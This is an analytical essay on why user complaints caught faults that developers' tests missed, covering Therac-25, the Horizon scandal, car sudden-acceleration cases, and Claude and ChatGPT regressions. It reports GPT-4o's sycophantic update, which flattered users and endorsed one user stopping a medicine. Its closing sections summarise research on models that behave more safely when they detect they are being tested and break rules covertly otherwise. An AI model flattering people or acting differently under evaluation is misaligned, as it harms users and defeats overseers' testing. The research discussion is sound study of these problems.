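The engineers' first day of tests would probably have found no fault whether or not the machine had one. They could not reproduce the failure, so they concluded that it had not happened. That inference holds only if the tests recreate the conditions of the accident, which the operator knew but did not realize were important.

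A second bug, which AECL found after another overdose at Yakima in January 1987, was hard to reproduce for a different reason. The program raised a counter by one on each pass through a set-up routine, and skipped a safety check whenever the counter was at zero. The counter could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. If an operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong place. If people press the button at random moments, 50 tests of the exact procedure that can trigger the fault would still have an 82% chance of missing it, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require about 770 tests.

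The Therac-20 contained the bug that killed the Tyler patients, but no one had noticed it. At the University of Chicago, students learning to use one kept blowing its fuses, sometimes three times a week when a new class arrived. After news of the Tyler accidents spread, the physicist there traced the blown fuses to the same editing error. The Therac-20's hardware cut off the beam, so the complaints he received were about fuses.

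### Horizon

In Marietta and Tyler, the patients' injuries eventually supported their complaints, but someone who complains about an accounting system has no burn to show. The Post Office, which the British government owns, began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches in 1999. Fujitsu supplied and ran it. Self-employed sub-postmasters managed most of the branches, and the Post Office expected them to pay the difference if the cash in the safe fell short of Horizon's total.

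Many subpostmasters rang the helpline about shortfalls they couldn't explain. Lee Castleton, in Bridlington, rang 91 times. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000, and in 2007 he lost and had to pay costs of £321,000, which bankrupted him. The judge held that because Castleton had signed the branch accounts, he had to show that they were wrong. Jo Hamilton, in Hampshire, says she followed the helpline's instructions and watched her shortfall double. She says she was told that nobody else was having this trouble. She pleaded guilty to false accounting.

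Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020) summarises the sub-postmasters' case in the later litigation that many shortfalls were not real and came from bugs in Horizon, other problems with the system or poor training. The Post Office answered that Horizon was robust. But robustness describes how often a system fails, which could not settle whether the shortfall in a particular branch was real. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their books every month for 15 years, and bugs create a serious false shortfall in one monthly account out of 1,000. The system avoids this error in 99.9% of accounts but still produces 2,160 false shortfalls. If theft causes another serious shortfall in every 1,000 accounts, then half of the sub-postmasters with a serious shortfall are innocent. Prosecutors saw only the accounts with shortfalls, so they could not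 use the 99.9% figure to work out which sub-postmasters were innocent.

Telling sub-postmasters that they were alone kept weak complaints from adding up. If each unexplained shortfall only doubled the odds of a serious bug, ten independent complaints would raise the probability from 1% to 91%, but a sub-postmaster who didn't know about the other nine had only her own. She also had to explain why only her branch, among thousands using the same software, had gone wrong, and the sensible explanation would have been that she had made a mistake.

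The Post Office and Fujitsu were able to connect the complaints. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), which lists Horizon's faults by year, begins with a bug that caused receipts and payments not to match at about 60 branches in 2010. Notes of a meeting between the two companies record a worry that telling the branches about the bug could damage confidence in Horizon and affect court cases in which sub-postmasters were disputing its figures.

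People outside the Post Office brought the reports together. In 2009 the magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven sub-postmasters, and that autumn Alan Bates, who had lost his branch in 2003, helped found a campaign group. The campaign led to a lawsuit with 555 claimants, who together obtained internal documents that no individual sub-postmaster had seen. The documents showed that Fujitsu's staff could alter a branch's data remotely, which the Post Office had long denied.

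Mr Justice Fraser decided the technical questions in the High Court's *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (16 December 2019). He held that bugs could cause false shortfalls and had done so on many occasions. According to Henderson Chambers, he found that Horizon was "not remotely robust" from 2000 to 2010, slightly more robust in the next few years, and more robust from 2017. The *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019), revealed through the public inquiry, said that the Post Office had "lost on virtually every point" except the quality of the current version.

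Counts of the convictions vary. Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* gives more than 700 between 1999 and 2015, a figure that usually refers to cases the Post Office itself prosecuted. The public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams also counted cases brought by other prosecutors and estimated that about 1,000 people were convicted, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* adds that only 50 to 60 of those prosecuted were not convicted and that about 236 went to prison. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament took the very unusual step of quashing hundreds more by statute.

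Williams published the first volume of his report, on the human cost and compensation, in July 2025. He found a real possibility that Horizon contributed to 13 suicides. He also reached the early conclusion, quoted in The Independent, that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or at least should have known that the first version of Horizon could make errors.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has not yet published its full account of who knew what, and says it will publish all the remaining volumes together. Williams (2026), *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, dated 8 July, explains that the first volume had taken up most of his time in the months after the hearings ended. Rowe reports that Williams was then still some months from finishing, and that police were concentrating on 15 suspects, 12 of whom they had interviewed under caution. By 30 September 2026, more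 than 14,000 claimants had received about £1.73 billion, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The department has also announced an independent investigation into the software that branches used before Horizon.

### The English rule on computers

When the Post Office installed Horizon, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 still required anyone relying on a computer's records in an English criminal case to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any malfunction hadn't affected the records' accuracy. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. It argued that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or come from data-entry mistakes, which section 69 didn't help to catch, and that certifying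 complex systems was becoming impractical. The Post Office, which prosecuted its own cases, had told the Commission that the requirement was too strict.

Parliament repealed section 69 in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, and SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) traces the present position to that Act. Courts then applied an older common-law presumption about mechanical instruments. Under this presumption, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

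The best argument for the presumption is practical. Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025) notes that prosecutors now use computer evidence in everything from complex fraud to driving offences, which they prosecute in large numbers. If they had to prove in every speeding case that the camera's software was sound, they would spend a lot of money confirming what is nearly always true. The presumption is also rebuttable, as Mason (2025) points out in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, so a driver with a real reason to doubt the camera can still challenge its evidence.

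That last point assumes that the accused can get hold of a reason. A driver accused of speeding may be able to, because she can ask for the camera's calibration certificate or produce her own dashboard recording. A sub-postmaster needed Fujitsu's error logs, but to get them she had to persuade a court that there was something to look for, and the logs were the evidence that would have persuaded it. Seema Misra's lawyers asked repeatedly for more disclosure about Horizon before her trial in 2010 and didn't get it. A jury convicted her of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

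Ladkin, Littlewood and colleagues (2020), in *The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence*, criticise the Commission's reasoning about obvious errors. Large programs always contain faults, and many of these appear only in rare circumstances and produce results that look normal, as when a false shortfall looks exactly like a real one. On this view, asking whether the computer "was working" makes little sense, because a computer can work as usual and still get one branch's accounts wrong.

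Bringing back section 69 would not solve this. In 1993 the House of Lords allowed a store detective to vouch for a shop's tills because the witness needed only to be familiar with how the system operated. Fujitsu's staff gave evidence for the Post Office that Horizon was reliable, and they would presumably have signed certificates too. Probable Futures, a research project on AI in law enforcement, calls both section 69 and the presumption outdated, partly because courts now receive output from probabilistic systems, which can give a wrong answer while operating correctly.

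In 2020, a group of lawyers and computer scientists led by the barrister Paul Marshall made a better proposal. Anyone relying on computer evidence would first have to hand over the system's known error records, its audits and an account of how its owner manages faults. The court could then presume that the system worked, unless the records didn't exist or the material raised serious doubt, in which case the owner would have to prove that the particular output was right. This would take little work for a speed camera with a clean record, and it would have exposed Horizon's bug lists in the first trial.

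The Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on reforming the presumption from 21 January to 15 April 2025. In September 2026 its page still listed the call as closed, and no government response appears to have followed. The government that opened the call has since left office, and the presumption is still in force.

### Cars that sped up by themselves

The complaints in these two cases deserved belief even though the maker denied them, but not every such complaint does. In the 1980s hundreds of Audi 5000 drivers complained just as sincerely that when they shifted out of park, the car shot forwards or backwards at full power, and that pressing the brake did nothing. Some of the resulting accidents were fatal. In 1986 the television programme *60 Minutes* showed an Audi's accelerator pedal moving by itself, but an expert witness for people suing the company had modified the car to make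 this happen.

*An Examination of Sudden Acceleration*, published in 1989 by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, looked at several makes and found no fault that could produce what the drivers described. A car's brakes can hold it against a wide-open throttle at low speed, so the throttle and the brakes would have had to fail at the same instant and then both recover without leaving a trace. The report concluded that in cases with no sign of a malfunction, drivers had pressed the accelerator when they meant to brake. It also found that the Audi's idling speed could surge, which might startle a driver, and that the pedal layout might make a mistake more likely.

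The psychologist Richard Schmidt (1989), in *Unintended Acceleration*, explained how an honest driver could be wrong about which pedal she pressed. A foot aimed at the brake sometimes lands a few centimetres to one side, and the driver gets no signal that it has missed. When the car surges, she presses harder on what she takes to be the brake. She knows that she meant to brake and that she pushed a pedal as hard as she could, but she is inferring which pedal it was, even if it doesn't feel that way. After Audi fitted a lock that kept the car in park until the driver pressed the brake, reports dropped sharply. The lock changed nothing in the engine or the brakes, so the drop would be hard to explain if either had been at fault.

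Toyota's case was more mixed, because some of the drivers were right about the car. In August 2009 an off-duty police officer and three members of his family died near San Diego when a Lexus lent to them by a dealer would not slow down because an ill-fitting floor mat had trapped the accelerator. The same thing had happened days earlier to another customer who borrowed the car, and who freed the pedal and told the dealer. Toyota recalled millions of cars over floor mats and, in early 2010, over pedals that could stick. In 2014 it agreed to pay $1.2 billion to end a criminal investigation, and admitted that it had misled the public about both defects.

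Many owners suspected the electronics instead. NHTSA asked NASA engineers experienced with complex control software to examine the throttle system. In 2011 the engineers reported finding no electronic fault that could cause the large, uncontrolled accelerations drivers described. The transport secretary announced that this settled the question, but NASA cautioned in its report that failing to find proof did not vindicate the system, because no realistic amount of testing could rule out every error in such complicated software. NHTSA also read the data recorders from 58 cars whose drivers had reported sudden acceleration, and 35 of them showed no braking.

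*Bookout v. Toyota*, which went to trial in Oklahoma in 2013, produced the strongest evidence on the other side. In 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in a 2005 Camry when, by her account, it would not stop. The crash injured her and killed her passenger. Michael Barr, a software engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, had spent months studying source code that Toyota had to show him. He told the jury that one corrupted bit of memory could shut down the part of the program that controlled the throttle, along with several of the safety checks meant to catch such a failure. Engineers deliberately shut that part down in real Camrys, and the results supported his testimony. He also said that NASA had mistakenly believed the memory had a form of error protection.

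The jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million, and the company settled before the jury could consider punitive damages. Barr's testimony about the memory undercuts part of NASA's clean result, since the engineers may have passed over a failure they thought impossible. It doesn't show how often such a failure happens, and nobody found a corrupted bit in Bookout's car. A corrupted bit would not have survived the engine being switched off, so the failure to find one is very weak evidence either way. The long skid marks from her parking brake show that she was trying to stop, but a driver pressing the wrong pedal would have pulled the parking brake too. The jury only had to decide what was more likely than not in one car. Pedal error is still the better explanation for most of the other complaints, given the recorder data and the thousands of crashes a year in which American drivers hit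 the wrong pedal.

### Logs, reproduction and pooling

| | Who held the records | Whether anyone reproduced the fault | How reports came together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Hardly anyone, as the machine kept no audit trail | A hospital physicist and an operator did | Through a users' group, from 1986 |
| Horizon | Fujitsu and the Post Office | Fujitsu traced many bugs, but sub-postmasters had no means to | Through the press and a campaign group, from 2009 |
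| Audi | Nobody, as the cars had no data recorders | No one found a fault that matched the reports | Through NHTSA and television, early on |
| Toyota | The car's recorder, which at first only Toyota's equipment could read | Yes for mats and pedals; for software, only by causing the failure deliberately | Through NHTSA and the press |

Pooling their reports helped the sub-postmasters more than anything else did. It did nothing comparable for the Audi drivers, many of whom made similar complaints but most of whom were wrong. A bug in shared software and a pedal mistake that drivers tend to make will both produce many similar complaints from people who have never met, and publicity then prompts more. Investigators can learn from pooled reports that there is a common cause, but they still have to find out whether it lies in the machine or in the people using it.

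Reproducing the fault settles that question, but the weight of a failed attempt depends on who tried and how. AECL's engineers gave up after a day, without typing as fast as the operator had. NHTSA's investigators could test the brakes and throttle against what the drivers had described, and they had an alternative explanation that led to its own prediction about the shift lock. Their failure to find a fault is therefore much better evidence than AECL's that there was none, though AECL and the carmaker gave their customers the same answer.

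A company's records matter most when a fault leaves no other trace. Fujitsu's logs could have cleared a sub-postmaster, and a Toyota recorder could show that a driver never braked. If a company refuses to produce such records, a court has some reason to suspect that they would hurt its case, though ordinary cost and confidentiality can also explain a refusal. The presumption that computers work removes the pressure to disclose, because the company wins if nobody examines the records. Marshall's proposal would require the company to disclose them before relying on the presumption, which would have changed the outcome for Seema Misra but probably not for the Audi drivers.

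## AI users' complaints that developers' evaluations missed

People who use an AI chatbot are in much the same position as the sub-postmasters. The company that built the system also runs it, on computers its customers never see, and keeps most of the records. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both published accounts of failures that their own evaluations missed and that became known after users complained.

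### What the company tests and what people use

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tests a new version of ChatGPT's model before releasing it. The model answers fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding. Experienced employees talk to it to look for problems that the scores don't capture. Safety tests check for dangerous behaviour and can block a release. Finally, the company gives the new version to a small number of users and measures how often they click thumbs up or thumbs down, which of two answers they prefer and how they use it. All of these are developer evaluations, including the trial on users, because the company decides what to measure and what counts as success.

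The model is only one part of the product. The company also chooses the servers that run it, how long the model reasons before answering, and how much of a conversation it keeps in memory. The company also writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's messages. It can change any of these without changing the model, and testing the model by itself doesn't show whether they work. Test questions also tend to be short, whereas a programmer may work with Claude all morning, go to lunch and then carry on in the same session.

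### Three bugs in one month

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. At first, Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the investigation found three bugs in the systems that run the model.

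The earliest was a routing error. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer conversations, and the answers were worse. On 29 August, a routine change in how the servers shared work sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of requests.

A fault in 0.8% of requests sounds too rare for many people to notice, but people send many requests. If each request has the same chance of going wrong, independently of the others, the probability that a user who sends 50 meets the fault at least once is:

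$$1 - (1 - 0.008)^{50} \approx 33\%$$

In fact the requests weren't independent, because a conversation that reached the wrong server was likely to stay there. Suppose the 50 requests make up five conversations of ten, and each conversation stays on the server where it starts. Then only about 4% of users encounter the fault, but they typically get ten bad answers in a row. The total number of bad answers is the same as when many users each get one, but now Claude seems broken to a few users, and the others can't see what they are complaining about.

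Anthropic says users' reports were confusing and contradictory, and that about 30% of users of Claude Code, its programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The error rate also depended on where customers had bought access. On Amazon's cloud service, the error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, while on Google's it stayed below 0.0004% of requests. A customer who used Claude through Google and said nothing was wrong was almost certainly right about their own experience.

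On 25 August a second change began to corrupt some answers. Claude occasionally picked words that should almost never have appeared, so a reply to a question in English might contain a Thai greeting. A few screenshots of this would be enough to make an engineer investigate, whereas a hundred complaints that Claude "feels worse" could all come from a general negative mood online.

The remaining bug was in a compiler, a program that translates the model's calculations into instructions for the chips. A shortcut for finding the most probable next words sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on factors such as which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same question could get a good answer once and a bad one the next time. Engineers had unknowingly hidden the bug in December 2024 with a fix for a different problem, and they exposed it when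 they removed that fix in August.

Anthropic's engineers confirmed the compiler bug on one model, Haiku 3.5. User reports then led them to undo the change on another, Opus 3. They couldn't reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there too. They knew that this bug came and went, so they rightly gave that failure little weight. By contrast, AECL, the maker of the Therac-25, had treated its failure to reproduce an overdose as proof that there hadn't been one.

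### Why the evaluations looked normal

Anthropic gives several reasons why its tests missed these problems. One is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A model that makes a mistake and then corrects it passes a test that only checks whether the finished program works, but the user still sees the mistake and has to wait for the correction.

Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read customers' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback, so the engineers couldn't freely examine the evidence of the bug. Unlike the Post Office's refusals to disclose, these limits protect the people who complain. They also make a complaint sent through the official feedback button more useful than the same complaint on a forum, because it gives the engineers a conversation to examine.

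The company also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Noise is variation that comes from chance. A model chooses its words partly at random, so it can pass a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday although nothing has changed. Suppose a test has 500 tasks, and the model passes each of them about half the time. If the company runs the test before and after an update, the standard error of the difference, which is roughly how far apart two scores will typically be by chance alone, is:

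$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{500} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{500}} \approx 3.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

If the update really lowers the pass rate by 3 points, the company can't tell from its results, because a drop at least that large would appear about 17% of the time even if the update were harmless. The worse version would also score at least as well as the better one about 17% of the time. With roughly 2,200 tasks, 3 points would equal two standard errors, but a company that investigated only drops of at least that size would still miss a real 3-point drop half the time.

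The routing error was far harder to detect than that. It affected 0.8% of requests, so even if all of those had failed, a 50% score would have fallen by only 0.4 points. For a drop that small to equal two standard errors, each run would need about 125,000 tasks. In the worst hour the drop would have been 8 points, which a test of 500 tasks would probably have detected, but only if someone had run it during that hour on the servers customers were using. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on those servers.

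Noise is smaller if the model nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails the others. If only 50 of the 500 results change from one run to the next, the standard error falls to about 1.4 points, and a 3-point drop starts to look suspicious. Adding questions is an expensive way to reduce noise, which is presumably why the company also set out to develop evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one.

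Serious failures can be much rarer than 0.8%, and by the rule of three, even 1,000 trials without a failure cannot rule out one in about 300 uses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that the model will misbehave in answer to each question, even if it is as low as one in a million, rather than only recording whether it does. The highest of these probabilities rises in a regular way as the number of questions grows, so they can extend the trend beyond the questions they tested. Their forecasts worked for up to about a thousand times as many questions. But an evaluator has to choose the behaviour beforehand and draw questions like the ones that users will ask. A forecast about the model would also not have helped with the routing error, which began after release.

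### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic had to explain another decline. Users of Claude Code had been complaining since early March 2026 that it was forgetful, careless and less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, each of which affected different users at different times:

| In force | What Anthropic changed | Effect |
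|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | It lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium | Claude seemed less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April | It began deleting Claude's old reasoning after an hour's break, but a bug repeated the deletion at every later step | Claude forgot why it was doing things and repeated itself |
| 16 to 20 April | It told Claude to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 | Its code got worse |

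The model stayed the same through each of these changes. As Willison (2026) pointed out, the faults were in the harness, the software that connects a model to its users. According to Anthropic, customers who used the model directly through its programming interface, without Claude Code, were unaffected. An outside evaluator who tested the model that way would have correctly found no problem, but would not have tested the product people were complaining about.

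Anthropic's own tests had detected the effect of the cut in reasoning. They showed slightly lower intelligence at the medium setting and much shorter waits for most tasks, and the company judged the trade worthwhile. Many users disagreed. Anthropic added notices telling people they could change the setting back, but most left it at medium. They may have been content, or may never have worked out why Claude had become worse. Tests can measure the loss in quality, but the users' complaints were better evidence of whether the time saved was worth it.

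The deletion bug got past human reviewers, automated reviewers and several kinds of software test. It appeared only in sessions left idle for more than an hour, which ordinary tests rarely include. Employees use Claude Code themselves, but two unrelated experiments made the bug harder for them to notice. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude's reasoning appeared on screen and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff didn't see it even when they tried the version customers had. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

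Several weeks of internal testing showed no sign of harm from the word limits. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both of the models they tried, and Anthropic immediately withdrew the limits.

That evidence may be weaker than it looks, because Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran or how noisy they were. If it ran 20, each as noisy as the test of 500 tasks, there would be about a 45% chance of at least one showing a drop of 3 points or more for both models, even if the word limits did no harm. A company that checks enough evaluations after a complaint will usually find one that seems to confirm it, so the 3% drop doesn't by itself establish that the limits were to blame. Undoing the change was still sensible, since doing so had little downside and users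 were complaining.

### What the session logs showed

The most detailed complaint came from a GitHub account linked to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. According to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, she wrote that her team had searched months of logs to find out why Claude had become worse at complex engineering since February. Claude produced the analysis attached to her complaint.

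The same figures appear in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). Its introduction credits Claude with producing the report from the poster's own data, so the logs seem to come from a programmer called Ben and not, or not only, from Laurenzo. They cover 6,852 sessions and 234,760 actions between 30 January and 1 April:

| | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
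|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files that Claude hadn't recently read | 6% | 24% | 34% |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 actions | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The logs are much better evidence than a feeling that Claude has become lazy. A programmer in a bad mood may interrupt Claude more often, but his mood can't change how many files Claude opened before it edited one. The Audi drivers had no such record to support their first-hand reports.

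Even so, the way he used Claude changed over the same months. He ran one to three sessions at a time in February, and five to ten or more in early March, across ten projects. Different projects may need different amounts of reading. The percentages also imply about 1,200 edits in the earliest period and about 15,000 in the last. One of the report's most striking figures is also suspect. A script for catching phrases such as "good stopping point" caught 173 after 8 March and none before. But he wrote the script in response to such phrases, and it could hardly have caught any before March if it didn't exist then.

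The increase in sessions can't explain the earlier part of the decline, though. The number of files read per edit fell from 5.2 to 2.8 between the week of 9 February and the week of 16 February, when he was still running only a few sessions at a time. The way Claude worked had probably changed.

The report's explanation is less convincing than its counts. It connects the decline with a change in early March that hid Claude's reasoning from users. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the analysis probably misread the data, since Claude was still reasoning but users couldn't see it. He was probably right that hiding the reasoning did no harm, because the decline began weeks earlier. But his answer doesn't explain the decline in February. By the report's estimate, the typical length of Claude's reasoning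 had already fallen by two thirds in late February, when all of it was still visible.

Anthropic's three changes don't explain it either, since even the earliest, on 4 March, came too late. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) correctly says that the symptoms in Laurenzo's report closely match the three causes, although Anthropic's account doesn't verify all of her claims.

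One possible cause of the complaints about February is adaptive thinking, a feature that lets the model decide how much to reason about each step. According to Nolan, Cherny said it arrived early that month with a new model, Opus 4.6. When a Hacker News user sent in records of five bad sessions, Cherny read them and replied under the name bcherny. The user had set the reasoning to high, so the lower default wasn't the cause. Claude had done no reasoning in the steps where it made things up, while the steps with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suggested switching adaptive thinking off while the company investigated. One person who tried this reported a huge improvement, but the user who had sent in the sessions kept getting poor answers. Anthropic's later account doesn't list adaptive thinking among the causes. It may have been a minor problem, or the new model may just have behaved differently,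 but the complaints about February still lack a good published explanation.

### Worse, but on purpose?

Many users already thought the explanation was that Anthropic was secretly weakening Claude because it didn't have enough computing power for all its new customers. The company denied this in 2025, saying that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and denied it again in 2026. The denials prove very little, since a company that was doing this would probably deny it too.

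Users' experience proves just as little about the motive. A user who starts getting worse answers has good evidence of a decline, but a bug would produce much the same answers as a decision to save money.

The faults themselves are more informative, and they look like mistakes rather than secret attempts to save money. Inserting Thai greetings into English answers saves nothing. The deletion bug made Claude Code more expensive to run, because each deletion prevented the system from reusing text it had already processed. Anthropic thinks this is why some users reached their usage limits so quickly.

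Anthropic lowered the default for reasoning knowing that this would make the model somewhat less intelligent, and told users in a message inside the program. It says it wanted to shorten waits and help customers stay within their limits. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that Anthropic was using shorter waits as an excuse for another of the changes, the deletion of old reasoning, and really wanted to spend less on idle sessions. Anthropic did tell Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*. People who said "they've nerfed it" often meant both that Anthropic had knowingly reduced quality somewhat by lowering a setting, which is true, and that it had secretly weakened the model, for which there is no good evidence.

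The logs can partly test the theory that Anthropic rationed reasoning when it was busy. If it did, Claude should have reasoned less during American working hours, but from 8 March it reasoned about 18% less outside them. The report still concludes that the amount of reasoning depended on demand, partly because Claude seemed to reason more in some late-night hours. However, the figure for the best of those hours is based on 13 pieces of reasoning, and with 24 hours to compare, some will generally stand out by chance.

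Everything known about the causes comes from Anthropic, and some users didn't believe its account. Nolan reports that many felt "gaslit" because the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. One developer complained that people had made him question the quality of his own work. The users faced a credibility deficit because Anthropic trusted its tests too much, not because of any prejudice about who they were.

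Anthropic's accounts are believable where they admit fault, since a company gains little by inventing embarrassing bugs. They are weaker evidence that the list of faults is complete, because Anthropic has an interest in saying everything is fixed. InfoQ mentions a user who found the word limits still in the system prompt after the company said it had removed them. Other users noticed that Claude Code hands some work to a cheaper model more often than they expected, which Anthropic's account doesn't discuss.

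Outside measurements don't settle the question. Nolan reports that Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Veracode, which tests code for security holes, found that the newest Claude model introduced a vulnerability in 52% of its tasks, compared with 51% for an older model, Opus 4.1. Both figures could be right, because Kennedy's team tracked defects and unfinished tasks as well as security problems, and Veracode compared different models rather than one product before and after a change.

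Users were right about Claude, but the next complaint about an AI system may still be wrong. Centrum.cz's *Google má problém* reports a magazine's poll in which over 60% of some 1,200 voters said that Google's Gemini had got worse, but these voters chose to take part, and nobody has established a cause. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* reports a study of over a million votes which found that people can become harsher judges of models that haven't changed.

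### The update that users liked

In the third case, the users' verdict misled the company. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. One person said on Reddit that it had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026). OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

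Before the release, the fixed tests looked good, and the few users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had only this vague unease to weigh against the good results. It released the new version, a decision it now calls wrong.

The trial was a poor check for this fault because people tend to like flattery. Suppose a trial would favour the new version 90% of the time if it was sycophantic, and 60% if it wasn't. A favourable result then multiplies the odds of sycophancy by 1.5, so it should have made OpenAI slightly more worried. If the testers would feel uneasy about half of all sycophantic versions and a fifth of the others, their unease multiplies the odds by another 2.5. Together, the two would raise a 10% chance that the update was sycophantic to about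 29%. That would easily have justified a day of testing for sycophancy, though it isn't enough to conclude that the update was bad.

OpenAI also used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train this version and to help evaluate it. In training, it added a reward based on these ratings, which helped teach the model to be agreeable. A model trained to please users will get good ratings from them, so the ratings couldn't show whether users were favoring flattery.

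A thumbs up is an excellent report that a user liked an answer. OpenAI treated it as a report that the answer was good for the user, which the user couldn't judge from one reply. In its earlier, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

After the release, users shared screenshots of ChatGPT praising whatever they had typed, which let other people judge the replies. The person being flattered may find the reply reasonable, but a stranger who reads the screenshot has no stake in the praise. OpenAI says it was clear by Sunday, two days after the release was complete, that the model wasn't behaving as it should.

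The testers' unease deserves some caution too. They hadn't identified sycophancy, and some of them were more worried about changes in tone and style. The story is remembered because they turned out to be right. OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers feel uneasy about a version that then causes no trouble, and without that figure nobody can say how much weight their unease deserves in general. In this case, it was still a better guide than the users' approval, which was misleading.

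OpenAI responded by promising that such concerns could block a release even when the metrics are good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy. Those will help with sycophancy, but the next failure may well be one that nobody has written a test for.

### When the tests do find a decline

Companies can also detect a decline and release an update anyway, as a later change to ChatGPT shows. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model free ChatGPT users get, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae reports that, according to OpenAI's safety document, the new version makes more factual errors than the previous one on all six of the company's measures, though fewer than the model in use in August.

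Its score on a set of questions about mental health also fell, from 51.73 to 48.68. A drop of about 3 points could be chance in a test of 500 tasks, but here the standard error of the new score is only about 0.97. If the old score was equally precise, the drop is a little over twice its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation.

OpenAI's own evaluation would therefore support a person who complains that free ChatGPT has begun to get more facts wrong. The company could truthfully reply that it had tested the update thoroughly, but that would not answer her complaint. The update may still be reasonable, since shorter and less flattering answers have some value. Whether that value outweighs the extra errors is a judgment, like the one Anthropic made about reasoning and later reversed.

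### When the model recognises a test

In all these cases the company changed something or measured the wrong thing. A model may also behave differently when it can detect that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real conversations. The best models did far better than chance, though not as well as people.

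A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested models for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Models misbehaved less when their reasoning showed they thought they were being tested, and more when it showed they thought the situation was real. Behaviour also changed when the researchers altered how aware the models were of being tested, so the link was more than a coincidence.

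Neither company's account suggests that models recognising tests played any part in the failures of 2025 and 2026, and a routing error can be explained without it. But it would make a clean result weaker evidence, and a larger test wouldn't fix that. Adding tasks reduces noise, but if the model can recognise the first 500 as a test, it can probably recognise the next 5,000. Ordinary users don't have this problem because they are using the model for work, not testing it.

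## Telling sound user reports about AI from mistaken ones

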